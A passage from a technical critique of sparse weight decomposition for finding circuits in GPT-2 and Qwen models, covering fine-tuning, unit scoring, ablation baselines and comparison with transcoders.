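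Because the zero-data version needs no text, a researcher could in principle apply it at every step of training and watch circuits form. Yan and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Replacing all 48 matrices

Yan and colleagues decompose all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP computation into sparse paths by replacing the 48 weight matrices involved together, since a single replacement would leave most of the network dense. The factors have 26.77 million nonzero entries, about 32% as many as the original matrices. The replacement leaves the embeddings, normalization layers, nonlinear functions and final output matrix unchanged.

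The errors now accumulate from layer to layer, and replacing even one more matrix clearly increases them. In the layer-8 MLP at s = 0.5, replacing only the output matrix gives a CE delta of 0.0009, while replacing both matrices gives 0.0040. At s = 0.75, replacing the whole MLP gives a delta of 0.0205 with 16,384 calibration tokens. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* lists a version fitted on 1.05 million tokens with a delta of 0.0155. Using 64 times as much text therefore removes only about a quarter of the extra loss, so more calibration data alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

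Across the whole model, cross-entropy reaches 3.90, and fine-tuning lowers it to 3.44. Yan and colleagues do not report the original model's value, but the model card lists an increase of 0.151 for the fine-tuned version. If both numbers come from the same evaluation, the original's cross-entropy is about 3.29. That is plausible for GPT-2 Small, since *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.139 on a different collection of web text.

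| GPT-2 Small | Cross-entropy | Perplexity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (inferred) | 3.29 | 27 |
| All 48 matrices factorized | 3.90 | 49 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.44 | 31 |

Factorization therefore adds about 0.61 to the loss, and fine-tuning removes about three-quarters of that. Factorizing only the layer-8 output matrix at s = 0.75 adds 0.0083. Forty-eight such increases would total only 0.40, although the full-model factors are less sparse than that matrix's factors. Either some matrices are much more sensitive than that one or the errors amplify one another, and probably both. This comparison is only approximate because, according to the model card, the full-model delta comes from a separate evaluation and should not be compared numerically with the single-matrix values.

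The errors within individual layers look modest by comparison. Yan and colleagues measure a relative squared output error below 4% for every query, key and value matrix, and about 6% for the attention output matrices in the middle layers. An error of a few percent is evidently too large when it occurs in every layer.

### How the fine-tuning works

Yan and colleagues adjust the factors' nonzero values with the AdamW optimizer, which scales each update based on the size of recent gradients.

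| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Objective | Next-token cross-entropy on FineWeb-Edu |
| Length | 2,000 steps, batches of 8 sequences, 16.38 million tokens in total |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, reached over the first 1% of steps, followed by a linear fall to zero |
| AdamW constants | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |
| Gradient control | Rescale all factor gradients together to a root mean square of 1 before each step |
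| Precision | bfloat16 for training, float32 for evaluation |

These settings allow only small changes to any one value. AdamW moves a value by roughly the learning rate at most per step, and the learning rates over the whole run add up to about 0.0005. The improvement comes from small adjustments across 26.77 million values.

Yan and colleagues keep all the original parameters frozen, but the released model's card includes the biases (the constants added after each multiplication) because they "belong to the fixed-support fine-tuned checkpoint". This may be a packaging choice, or the biases may have changed as well. Comparing the released biases with GPT-2's would show whether they did.

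### What good loss leaves open

The fine-tuning objective rewards accurate next-token prediction and does not involve the original model, so the replacement lowers its loss by not copying GPT-2's systematic mistakes. In the equation for the CE delta, training can lower the loss through the second term while KL stays the same or rises.

Part of the drop from 3.90 to 3.44 may also come from adapting to the test corpus rather than repairing the damage. GPT-2 was trained on a different collection of web pages, while the replacement is fine-tuned for four passes over a sample of FineWeb-Edu and then tested on other FineWeb-Edu text. Fine-tuning the original GPT-2 on the same tokens would measure the effect of adaptation alone, but Yan and colleagues do not report that control. If the original also improved, the repaired model would trail it by more than 0.15.

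Training the factorized model to match the original's outputs would correct the objective, but it would not guarantee that both models use the same mechanism. Braun and colleagues tested this with SAEs inserted into the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before its layer-6 attention. They trained one kind to reproduce the activations at that point, and another to minimise the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. They then compared an SAE of each kind that increased the loss by nearly the same amount, 0.145 and 0.144. The SAE trained on predictions produced activations much further from the original's in every later layer, so it may have reached similar outputs through different computations.

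SWD's fine-tuning is less constrained than Braun and colleagues' training. They kept the rest of GPT-2 frozen, whereas SWD can change the values in all 48 pairs of factors together, and its objective does not include matching the original model's predictions. Each change is small, which makes a complete reorganization less likely, but many small changes can still move computation from one unit to another. That would change the circuit without necessarily changing the loss.

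Braun and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a penalty for departing from the original's activations in later layers. The resulting SAE raised the loss by only 0.125 and matched those activations about as well as the SAE trained on local reconstruction. The same two terms, KL on the predictions and squared error on intermediate activations, could replace next-token loss in SWD's fine-tuning without changing the connections. Yan and colleagues report the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy but not its KL divergence from the original. Until someone measures that divergence, along with the task margins and the activations in each layer, a circuit from the fine-tuned factors is best read as a circuit of a closely related model.

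## Scoring units and selecting a circuit for a task

The choice of task affects SWD only at this step. Yan and colleagues use some of the task's prompts to rank the bottleneck units, take the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and test that circuit on other prompts.

### The procedure

The scores and the average activations for mean ablation come from the training prompts, and the published results come from the test prompts. The task margin on a prompt x is g(x), and Q(M) is the average of g over a set of prompts for a model M.

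Each unit gets the score

aᵢ = average over training prompts of max(0, zᵢ · ∂g/∂zᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the unit's activation at the position where the model predicts the answer, and the gradient ∂g/∂zᵢ is how fast the margin rises as zᵢ increases. Their product is a linear estimate of how much the unit adds to the margin compared with an activation of zero. The max sets negative estimates to zero before averaging, so prompts on which a unit lowers the margin don't count against it.

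Scoring all 768 units takes one backward pass per prompt, because a unit's gradient is the dot product of its write vector with the gradient at the layer's output. The score also doesn't depend on how the solver scaled the factors. Doubling a read vector and halving the matching write vector leaves AB unchanged, and the score stays the same because zᵢ doubles while the gradient halves.

The later layers are nonlinear, however, so the estimate can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which Yan and colleagues cite for the score, compares such estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27). The largest outlier came from the docstring task, where corrupting one connection slightly raised the margin and the linear estimate exaggerated the rise. Those scores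 were for connections between large components, so the 27% figure may not apply to SWD units. Still, the weak fit is a good reason to use the score only to rank candidates and to judge the circuit by ablation.

Sorting the units once by score gives a series of nested sets, in which S_k contains the k highest-ranked units. Yan and colleagues then make two interventions on the test prompts:

- **Keep.** The units in S_k compute their activations as usual, and every other unit in the replaced layer takes its training average μᵢ.
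- **Ablate.** The units in S_k take their training averages, and the others compute as usual.

With M for the replacement model before any ablation, the two measures are

sufficiency = Q(M keeping only S_k) / Q(M),

necessity drop = Q(M) − Q(M with S_k ablated).

Sufficiency is a ratio, but the necessity drop is measured in logits, which makes it hard to compare between tasks or models. A drop of 1 logit is half of the margin in a task with a margin of 2, but only an eighth in a task with a margin of 8.

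A circuit's size has two measures, the number of selected units and the number of active edges. A selected unit that lacks reads or lacks writes adds to the unit count but not to the edge count. For each level of sufficiency or necessity drop, Yan and colleagues report the smallest size among the top-k sets that reach it.

### A layer with four units

In an invented example of the pronoun task, half of the prompts contain a male name and half a female name. Each unit pushes the logit of "he" up or down relative to "she", and the contributions of all units add together. On prompts with a female name, the right answer is "she", so a push towards "he" lowers the margin.

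| Unit | z, male / female | Push towards "he" per unit of z | Added to margin, male / female | Score | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 / 10 | 0.5 | +5 / −5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Gender | 2 / −2 | 1 | +2 / +2 | 2 | 5 |
| Male-name | 2 / 0 | 1 | +2 / 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Suppressor | −1 / 1 | 1 | −1 / −1 | 0 | 6 |

The rest of the model adds 6 to the margin on every prompt, so the total margin is 14 on male prompts and 2 on female prompts, for an average of 8. The four training averages are 10, 0, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the test prompts have the same activations as the training prompts.

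| Selected units | Edges | Margin, keep | Sufficiency | Margin, ablate | Necessity drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Constant | 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Constant, gender | 15 | 8 | 1.00 | 6 | 2 |
| Constant, gender, male-name | 19 | 9 | 1.125 | 5 | 3 |
| All four | 25 | 8 | 1.00 | 6 | 2 |

The published circuit size for a sufficiency of 1 would be two units and 15 edges. The gender unit alone also reaches a sufficiency of 1, with five edges, but no top-k set contains only that unit because the constant unit ranks above it. The circuit sizes that Yan and colleagues report are therefore upper bounds, since there may be a smaller circuit made from the same units that is not a top-k set.

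### Large constant activations

The constant unit has the highest score, but keeping or ablating it makes no difference. The score measures how far its activation is from zero, while mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, which it already equals.

To a first approximation, mean-ablating a unit lowers the margin on a prompt by (zᵢ − μᵢ) · ∂g/∂zᵢ. Averaged over the prompts, this is the covariance between the unit's activation and its gradient. Mean ablation therefore lowers the average margin only if the unit tends to be more active on prompts where increasing its activation raises the margin more. The score also includes the term μᵢ · ∂g/∂zᵢ, which can be large even for a unit whose activation hardly varies.

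Using the average of (zᵢ − μᵢ) · ∂g/∂zᵢ as the score would remove the mismatch. In the example it gives 0, 2, 1 and −1, which equal the effects of ablating each unit. It would add almost no computation, because the procedure already computes the averages.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of score. When each prompt has a counterpart, such as the same sentence with a plural subject, they multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations. Without counterparts, they multiply the gradient by the activation and then test with mean ablation, which is the same mismatch as in SWD. They still found small circuits that preserved the behaviour well, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking. It could affect SWD more, because the solver fits the factors to raw activations and some units may mainly carry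 a layer's constant output. Yan and colleagues don't report a centred score, so we don't know how many units are in their circuits because of this constant output.

### Units that lower the margin

The suppressor works against the right answer on every prompt. It scores zero and ranks last, so every smaller circuit replaces its activation with the average. That removes its harmful effect, and sufficiency rises to 1.125 in the three-unit circuit.

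If the model's margin is 8, a circuit with a margin of 9 is as far off as one with a margin of 7. If the aim is to explain how the model arrives at its margin, the suppressor is part of the explanation. However, Yan and colleagues look for the smallest circuit whose sufficiency is at least some value, so their procedure accepts any overshoot. Requiring sufficiency to be between, for example, 0.95 and 1.05 would exclude circuits that overshoot by more than 5%.

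Including suppressing parts would not always keep the ratio near 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selects features by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so its circuits can include suppressing parts, yet one of them still scores 3.48 on a similar measure. According to the paper, this means that the circuit favours the expected continuation far more strongly than the full model does.

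The choice of factorization can make the problem worse. The signed sum of zᵢ · ∂g/∂zᵢ over all units equals the dot product of hAB with the gradient at the layer's output, so it is the same for every exact factorization of a matrix. The sum of the positive terms alone can differ between factorizations. For example, one factorization might have a single unit that adds 1 to the margin, while another has a unit that adds 6 and a unit that subtracts 5. With the second, the circuit search can keep the unit that scores 6 and ablate the other, which produces a large margin with few units even though the layer as a whole contributes only 1. With about 84 SWD paths through each entry of the GPT-2 matrix at s = 0.5, many such opposing pairs are possible.

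A comment on the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a general form of this problem. In a large network, a search over which parts to ablate can find sets whose effects cancel to produce the desired output. The post itself reports a test on small weight-sparse transformers like those of Gao and colleagues, using a pronoun task changed so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which no model would have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. That pruning method optimises a mask directly for low task loss. SWD's single ranking allows at most 768 circuits for the GPT-2 matrix, which leaves much less room to find an accidental solution.

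### The empty circuit

In the four-unit example, a circuit with no units has a sufficiency of 0.75. The keep intervention ablates units only in the replaced layer, so the other layers still produce most of the margin. The single-matrix experiments also ablate units in only one layer. GPT-2 Small has 11 other MLP layers and 12 attention layers, and IOI in particular relies on attention heads that copy names. A high sufficiency in these experiments may therefore be weak evidence that the selected units matter for the task.

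The usual correction is to subtract the empty circuit's margin. Arora and colleagues do this with two measures that they take from earlier work, including *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024):

faithfulness = (Q(M keeping only S) − Q(empty)) / (Q(M) − Q(empty)),

completeness = (Q(M with S ablated) − Q(empty)) / (Q(M) − Q(empty)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the example, the constant unit alone has a faithfulness of 0, and adding the gender unit brings it to 1. With the male-name unit it reaches 1.5, which shows the overshoot much more clearly than a sufficiency of 1.125. Both measures become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, but the layer then barely affects the task, so there is little to explain.

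The empty circuit used as a baseline has to ablate the same parts as the circuit test. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the circuit test ablates MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaves the attention heads intact, but the baseline ablates every attention head and every MLP neuron. A circuit with no neurons could then score well above zero, because the attention heads and early layers still contribute to its performance but not to the baseline's.

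SWD's empty circuit sets every unit to its average, so the layer outputs its average over the task's training prompts wherever the scores and averages apply. This circuit is the task version of the ablation baseline missing from the cross-entropy results, and measuring it takes just as little compute.

The necessity drop doesn't need this correction, since ablating nothing gives a drop of zero. A clear drop on the test prompts shows that the selected units contribute something that the other layers don't replace, so in the single-matrix experiments the necessity results are stronger evidence than the sufficiency results. But judging the size of a drop requires comparing it with the drop from ablating all the units, which equals Q(M) − Q(empty).

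The problem is smaller when SWD replaces all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small. If every unit is fixed at its average value, hardly any information about the name in a pronoun prompt can reach the final position, so the average margin should be near zero when both answers are equally common. The margin may stay above zero on the greater-than task, where a constant preference for later years helps on every prompt.

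### Random sets of units

A set of units that beats the empty circuit contributes something to the task, but a random set might perform equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) plots random circuits of equal size beside the selected ones for IOI, greater-than and docstring, three of the tasks on which Yan and colleagues test GPT-2.

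In the four-unit example, comparing the ranking with random selection shows that the top-ranked unit, with a sufficiency of 0.75, does worse than a single unit chosen at random, which averages 0.81. The top two units reach 1, above the average of 0.875 for two random units.

If the contributions add up as they do there, the random baseline has a simple form. With e for the sufficiency of the empty circuit, a random set of k units out of m has an average sufficiency of

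e + (k/m)(1 − e).

Comparing a very small circuit with random sets of units is practically the same as comparing it with the empty circuit. The comparison is a considerably harder test for a circuit that includes a large share of the layer's units. Since SWD units vary in size, the random sets should match the circuit in the number of active edges as well as the number of units.

### What the zero-data results need

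These baselines matter most for the zero-data factors, which the solver fits to W without any text. Yan and colleagues score and ablate these units on task prompts as usual, and conclude that they remain useful for circuits. They highlight two circuits at s = 0.375, one of three units with a test sufficiency of 0.962 on docstring and one of 256 units with 0.986 on greater-than. An average unit at that sparsity has 1,920 edges, so the circuits have roughly 5,800 and 490,000 active edges.

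The docstring circuit contains only 3 of the layer's 768 units, but how remarkable this is depends entirely on how faithful the empty circuit is. The table below gives the corrected faithfulness of both circuits for several assumed values of the empty circuit's faithfulness.

| Assumed sufficiency of the empty circuit | Docstring, 3 units | Greater-than, 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
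| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| *Average for a random set, if effects add up* | *0.004* | *0.33* |

If the model keeps half of its docstring margin without this layer's input-dependent output, the three units account for nearly everything the layer does. If it keeps 98%, the model performs worse with those units than with an empty circuit, and the 256 greater-than units do slightly worse than a random third of the layer.

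Yan and colleagues don't report results for the empty circuit or for random sets of units. Their random orthogonal factorization control instead changes the units, then selects among them with the same score. The README of *Sparse Weight Decomposition* lists "validation random controls" as a pipeline step, so the code apparently includes random baselines, but the README gives no results from them.

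The differences between tasks are also ambiguous without the baseline. Yan and colleagues find that high sufficiency is easiest to retain on greater-than, docstring and IOI, and hardest on the pronoun task. The zero-data units may suit the first three tasks better, or layer 8 may matter more for pronouns, so that ablating most of its units does more damage.

The necessity results for the same factors can partly settle this, because the rest of the model cannot inflate them. The missing numbers would also be quick to obtain, since the released *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* include the calibrated GPT-2 factors and a loader that returns every unit's activation. They don't list the zero-data factors, but the code release has a configuration file for fitting them.

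### Mean or zero ablation

Yan and colleagues repeat the GPT-2 single-matrix tests with zero ablation, using the same factors, rankings and top-k sets. SWD still needs fewer active edges than the trained methods they compare it with. The greater-than circuit with 12,303 edges comes from this test and is the smallest one with a sufficiency of at least 1 at s = 0.75.

To first order, zero ablation removes zᵢ · ∂g/∂zᵢ from the margin and mean ablation removes (zᵢ − μᵢ) · ∂g/∂zᵢ. On average the two differ by μᵢ times the unit's average gradient. In the pronoun example that gradient is zero, because "he" and "she" are right equally often, so both ablations give the same average margins. In the greater-than task they can give different ones. For example, a unit with a constant activation of 10 could push the prediction towards later years, adding 2.5 to the margin whatever the starting year. Zero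 ablation would remove that 2.5, but mean ablation would have no effect because the unit's activation always equals its mean.

The choice between mean and zero ablation depends on what the circuit should explain. The unit helps produce the margin, but it doesn't compare the two years. Mean ablation isolates the parts whose activity depends on the prompt, which are usually the parts people want to find in a task like this. Zero ablation fits the SWD score better, since both use zero as the baseline, but it risks disrupting later layers.

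Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation consistently makes circuits look better. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports that circuits of attention heads tend to score higher with mean ablation on greater-than and docstring, and about the same with either method on IOI. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, zero ablation usually led to much smaller circuits at the same task loss. The author chose zero ablation for that reason, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for a simple pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes.

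Mean ablation also requires choosing which text to average over. Gao and colleagues average over the pretraining data when pruning. Yan and colleagues average over the task's own prompts, so the ablated units still carry whatever those prompts have in common. The number of prompts can also matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the score of a known IOI circuit keeps rising as more prompts are included in the average. SWD uses 600 prompts each for IOI and docstring, and 80,000 for greater-than.

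### Choosing the size of the circuit

The published procedure ranks units on the training prompts but does not set k there. Yan and colleagues evaluate a range of top-k sets on the test prompts and report the smallest one that reaches each target. They therefore use the same prompts to choose the circuit's size and to measure its quality. If several sets actually fall just short of the target, the one that happens to do best on those prompts can appear to reach it.

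The resulting bias is probably small, since the sets are nested and do similarly well on the same prompts. It should be largest for IOI and docstring, which have only 200 test prompts each. For example, if the effect of the ablation varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 times the average margin, the standard error of sufficiency is about 0.02 for 200 prompts, which is large enough to change whether a circuit meets a target. For the 12,240 greater-than prompts, it is about 0.003.

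The README of *Sparse Weight Decomposition* describes a safer procedure with three sets of prompts. The training set supplies the scores and averages, the validation set is used to choose the "smallest statistically admissible prefix" (a prefix is a top-k set), and the test set is used only for reporting. Fixing k before looking at the test results removes the bias. The paper lists only training and test examples, so it is unclear whether the published circuit sizes come from the two-way or the three-way split. The README also doesn't explain what makes a prefix statistically admissible or how many prompts the validation set contains.

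## Comparison with activation-based circuit discovery

Most circuit research starts from activations recorded while the model runs on prompts. Some methods use these activations to decide which existing parts of the model matter, and others use them to construct new parts. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) is an alternative only to methods that construct parts, such as transcoders. Methods that search among predefined parts can be applied to SWD units as well as to attention heads or neurons.

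### Searching among existing parts

Activation patching is the most direct search method. For IOI, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that use different names, copies one part's activation from the second run into the first, and records how much the task margin falls. Each part needs its own run. ACDC does the same with connections, one at a time, working backwards from the output. Attribution patching and edge pruning instead use gradients to assess all connections at once.

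Yan and colleagues describe SWD as complementary to these methods, and their unit score is a form of attribution patching. More thorough searches are practical for a single matrix. Ablating each of the 768 units in turn would replace the linear estimates with measured effects, and it takes 768 runs over the prompts, which is little work for GPT-2 Small. A greedy search would remove the least useful unit, measure the remaining 767 again, and repeat. Searching the whole layer this way takes 295,296 runs, but it could find circuits that no single ranking contains, such as the one-unit gender circuit in the invented pronoun example. A wider search is also more likely to find a set of units that works by accident, so its results would need testing on a separate set of prompts.

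Circuit sizes from the two approaches are not comparable, because "edge" means something different in each. In the CodeLlama circuit with about 1,550 edges, each edge connects two large components and carries a whole vector. In an SWD circuit, each edge is a single weight.

### Learning new parts from activations

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of learned features. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the output of a computation from its input. For an input h, a standard transcoder computes

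fⱼ = max(0, h·eⱼ + cⱼ),

output = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + d₀.

Here eⱼ is the read vector of feature j, dⱼ is its write vector, and cⱼ and d₀ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original output, plus a penalty λ(f₁ + … + fₙ) on the features' activity.

To see how the penalty produces sparsity, suppose that one feature has a write vector of length 1 and should contribute x along it. Training then pushes f towards the value that minimises (x − f)² + λf, which is x − λ/2 if that is positive and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 shrinks to 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 disappears. The penalty therefore leaves few features active for each input, but it adds some error to the output.

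Apart from the constants and the max, this is the same sum of paths as in SWD. But a transcoder has sparse activations and dense read and write vectors. In SWD, the read and write vectors are sparse, but nothing sets small activations to zero, so practically every unit is active on every input. The numbers below are for the replacements of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP output matrix, calculated from the published settings.

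| | SWD, s = 0.5 | SWD, s = 0.75 | Narrow transcoder | Wide transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 768 | 768 | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Edges per unit | 1,536 on average | 768 on average | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Edges in the whole replacement | 1.18 million | 0.59 million | 11.8 million | 47.2 million |
| Units active on one input | Nearly all | Nearly all | Few | Few |

A transcoder's sparsity is more useful for explaining a layer's output on a single prompt, because it gives a short list of features that account for the output, whereas SWD gives a sum of 768 terms. SWD's sparsity is more useful for describing the wiring, which is the same for all prompts. A unit's nonzero entries show every input and output it can use, while a transcoder feature connects to all of the layer's inputs and outputs.

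Attribution graphs rely on sparse activations. To build one, researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, run a single prompt, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. The input to each active feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus constants and the transcoders' errors. Each contribution equals the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number that depends on the two features' vectors. The active features become the graph's nodes, and the larger contributions become its edges. With SWD units, almost every unit in the model would be a node in every graph, so the graphs would need heavy pruning before anyone could read them.

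### The head-to-head experiment

Yan and colleagues train transcoders to replace the same single matrices as SWD, using text from the same corpus. They score, rank and mean-ablate the transcoder features in the same way as SWD units. The table compares the main SWD replacements (s = 0.5) with the transcoders. Its last column is the transcoder's CE delta minus SWD's, so a positive number means SWD preserves cross-entropy better.

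| Model | SWD tokens | Transcoder features | Transcoder tokens | Transcoder CE delta | Difference from SWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | 3,072 | 2.048 million | 0.000529 | −0.00036 |
| | | 12,288 | 2.048 million | 0.000979 | +0.00009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 3,072 | 25.17 million | 0.001654 | +0.00043 |
| | | 12,288 | 25.17 million | 0.002032 | +0.00081 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 3,072 | 33.55 million | −0.000057 | −0.00079 |
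| | | 12,288 | 25.17 million | −0.000098 | −0.00083 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 3,072 | 25.17 million | 0.001516 | +0.00078 |
| | | 12,288 | 25.17 million | 0.001229 | +0.00050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 24,576 | 134.22 million | 0.000398 | +0.00082 |
| | | 49,152 | 67.11 million | 0.000695 | +0.00112 |

All but the last pair fall within the tolerance of 0.001, although the wide transcoder for Qwen2.5-0.5B adds 66% more loss than SWD. SWD adds more loss in some pairs and less in others, so the matching rule does not consistently favour one method.

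Yan and colleagues find that SWD reaches the same sufficiency and necessity drop as the transcoders with substantially fewer active edges on all four GPT-2 tasks. SWD also selects fewer units. They report the same trend for edges on the three tasks they run on the Qwen models, including the 27B model. VPD, the other trained method in these comparisons, decomposes weights, so it belongs with the weight-based alternatives.

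The missing empty-circuit baseline affects this comparison less than it affects the sufficiency scores themselves. Two accurate replacements have nearly the same average output, so their empty circuits should have nearly the same margin, and a high baseline would make high sufficiency easy to reach for both methods. This argument doesn't apply to zero ablation, because a standard transcoder with all features at zero still outputs its learned constant d₀, while SWD outputs only the original layer's bias.

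### Where a fifteenfold difference comes from

Yan and colleagues give exact edge counts for one result, the greater-than task under zero ablation. SWD at s = 0.75 needs 12,303 edges to reach a sufficiency of at least 1, and the narrow transcoder needs 184,320. The breakdown below comes from the sizes of the units.

| | Active edges | Edges per unit | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow transcoder | 184,320 | 3,840 | 48 |
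| SWD, s = 0.75 | 12,303 | About 768 | About 16 |
| Ratio | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The number of units is the more interesting factor because it reflects how well the units fit the task. Needing a third as many units is an advantage if that result holds up. The other factor, a fivefold difference, comes from the sparsity Yan and colleagues imposed before looking at any task.

Comparing circuits by edge count therefore strongly favors SWD. At s = 0.75, an SWD circuit would need 240 average units, five times as many as the transcoder circuit, to have the same number of edges. At s = 0.5, it would need 120. The entire SWD replacement layer at s = 0.5 has as many edges as 307 transcoder features, so any transcoder circuit with more features than that has more edges than the whole SWD layer.

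This comparison is also unmatched. The s = 0.75 factors raise cross-entropy by 0.0083, about 16 times as much as the transcoder does, and Yan and colleagues present them as a sparser reference rather than a fair match. If the matched s = 0.5 factors also needed 16 units, the ratio of edges would fall from 15 to 7.5. Yan and colleagues report that the matched factors still need fewer edges than the transcoders on all four tasks, but they don't give the numbers.

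Pruning the transcoder might reduce the fivefold factor. Every nonzero weight of a transcoder feature counts as an active edge, and ordinary gradient training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Many of the 3,840 weights may be so small that deleting them would change little. A control experiment could delete the smallest weights of each feature, refit the rest, and count the edges again at equal cross-entropy. If half the edges could be removed this way, the factor would fall to 2.5. Yan and colleagues do not report such a control.

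Edge counts also leave out the bits needed to record where the nonzero weights are. With 8 bits per weight, a dense transcoder feature takes 30,720 bits. An average SWD unit at s = 0.75 takes about 6,100 bits for its weights and 2,800 for their positions, if the positions have no pattern. Including positions reduces SWD's advantage from a factor of 5 to about 3.4, which is still large.

A more basic objection is that people usually interpret a feature by checking whether the texts that activate it most strongly have something in common, and rarely by reading its weights. A circuit of 48 features that each fire on one recognizable pattern may be easier to understand this way than one of 16 units that are always active. A circuit can have a low edge count even if nobody can explain its units.

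### Tokens and computation

SWD used 125 times less text than the transcoders on GPT-2, and between about 12,000 and 66,000 times less on the Qwen models. Yan and colleagues note that these ratios measure data, not computation. Each training token adds an update to a transcoder, whereas each SWD calibration token only adds to the Gram matrix. The solver does the same amount of work whether that matrix came from a thousand tokens or a million.

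By a rough operation count, fitting SWD takes about 10 times less computation than training the narrow GPT-2 transcoder, not 125 times less. Training the transcoder takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. The SWD solver spends most of its operations on products with the 3,072 by 3,072 Gram matrix. Each product takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, and a few products in each of the 200 updates to A come to roughly 10¹³. The real ratio depends on the implementation, and Yan and colleagues do not report running times for the two methods.

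The estimate leaves out the compute needed to collect activations, which requires running the original model on every token. In a large model, this can take more compute than training the transcoder. Running 134 million tokens through half the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute, while the amount needed for 2,048 tokens is negligible. Because SWD needs less text, it is most useful for large models and for people who want to analyze many layers without storing huge numbers of activations. But the solver's compute grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width, so its share of the total also increases in wider models.

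### Replacing a whole MLP

The single-matrix experiment uses transcoders in an unusual way. People normally use a transcoder to replace an entire MLP, because its features map directly from one point in the residual stream to another and bypass the MLP's nonlinearity. The output matrix alone is linear, so there is no nonlinearity to bypass.

A transcoder could copy this linear map exactly. Any number z equals max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so two features can replace one SWD-style path. The GPT-2 matrix needs 768 paths, so 1,536 features would reproduce it, with about half of them active on any input. The narrow transcoder has twice that many features, so its remaining error comes from the pressure to keep most features inactive and from imperfect training, not from a lack of capacity.

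The setting also makes each feature larger. A feature that replaces the output matrix reads 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 residual coordinates. One that replaces the whole MLP reads the residual stream instead, so it has 1,536 edges (768 + 768) rather than 3,840. An average SWD unit at s = 0.5 has 1,536 edges too. In the transcoder's usual role, the difference in edges per unit therefore disappears at the matched setting. (Another experiment by Yan and colleagues splits the MLP's input matrix into 1,536 units. If they did the same here, units in that matrix would average 768 edges.)

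Yan and colleagues compare SWD with a transcoder on GPT-2's layer-8 MLP. For SWD, they factorize the MLP's two weight matrices and keep the original nonlinearity between them. The transcoder has 24,576 features and was trained on 6.29 million tokens, 384 times as many as SWD used. Its CE delta is 0.0035, close to SWD's 0.0040.

The circuit results are mixed. SWD often needs fewer edges for the same necessity drop and is competitive on edges overall, while the transcoder is competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and selected units. This is expected given the structure of the two replacements. A single transcoder feature is a complete path through the MLP, whereas an SWD circuit needs units from both matrices, and the input-matrix units can interact through the nonlinearity before their effects reach the output.

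This experiment better shows how SWD compares with transcoders as people use them. It supports SWD as a low-compute alternative with circuits of roughly similar size, but SWD's broad advantage in the single-matrix experiments does not fully carry over. The experiment covers only one layer of one small model and one setting of the transcoder's sparsity penalty, and a different penalty might give different circuits.

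### Connections between units in different layers

The edges so far connect units to neurons or to residual stream coordinates. To follow a computation through several layers, researchers also need to know which units affect one another. The direct connection from an earlier unit to a later one, often called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier unit's write vector and the later unit's read vector.

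Units in different MLP layers remain densely connected despite SWD's sparsity. With the published settings, an average unit in an MLP output matrix writes to 192 of the 768 residual coordinates, and an average unit in a later MLP input matrix reads from 192. If the positions are unrelated, the two units share about 48 coordinates and almost certainly share at least one, so almost every earlier unit has some connection to almost every later one.

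Transcoder features have the same problem, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures how serious it is. The experiment uses a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features. There are about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

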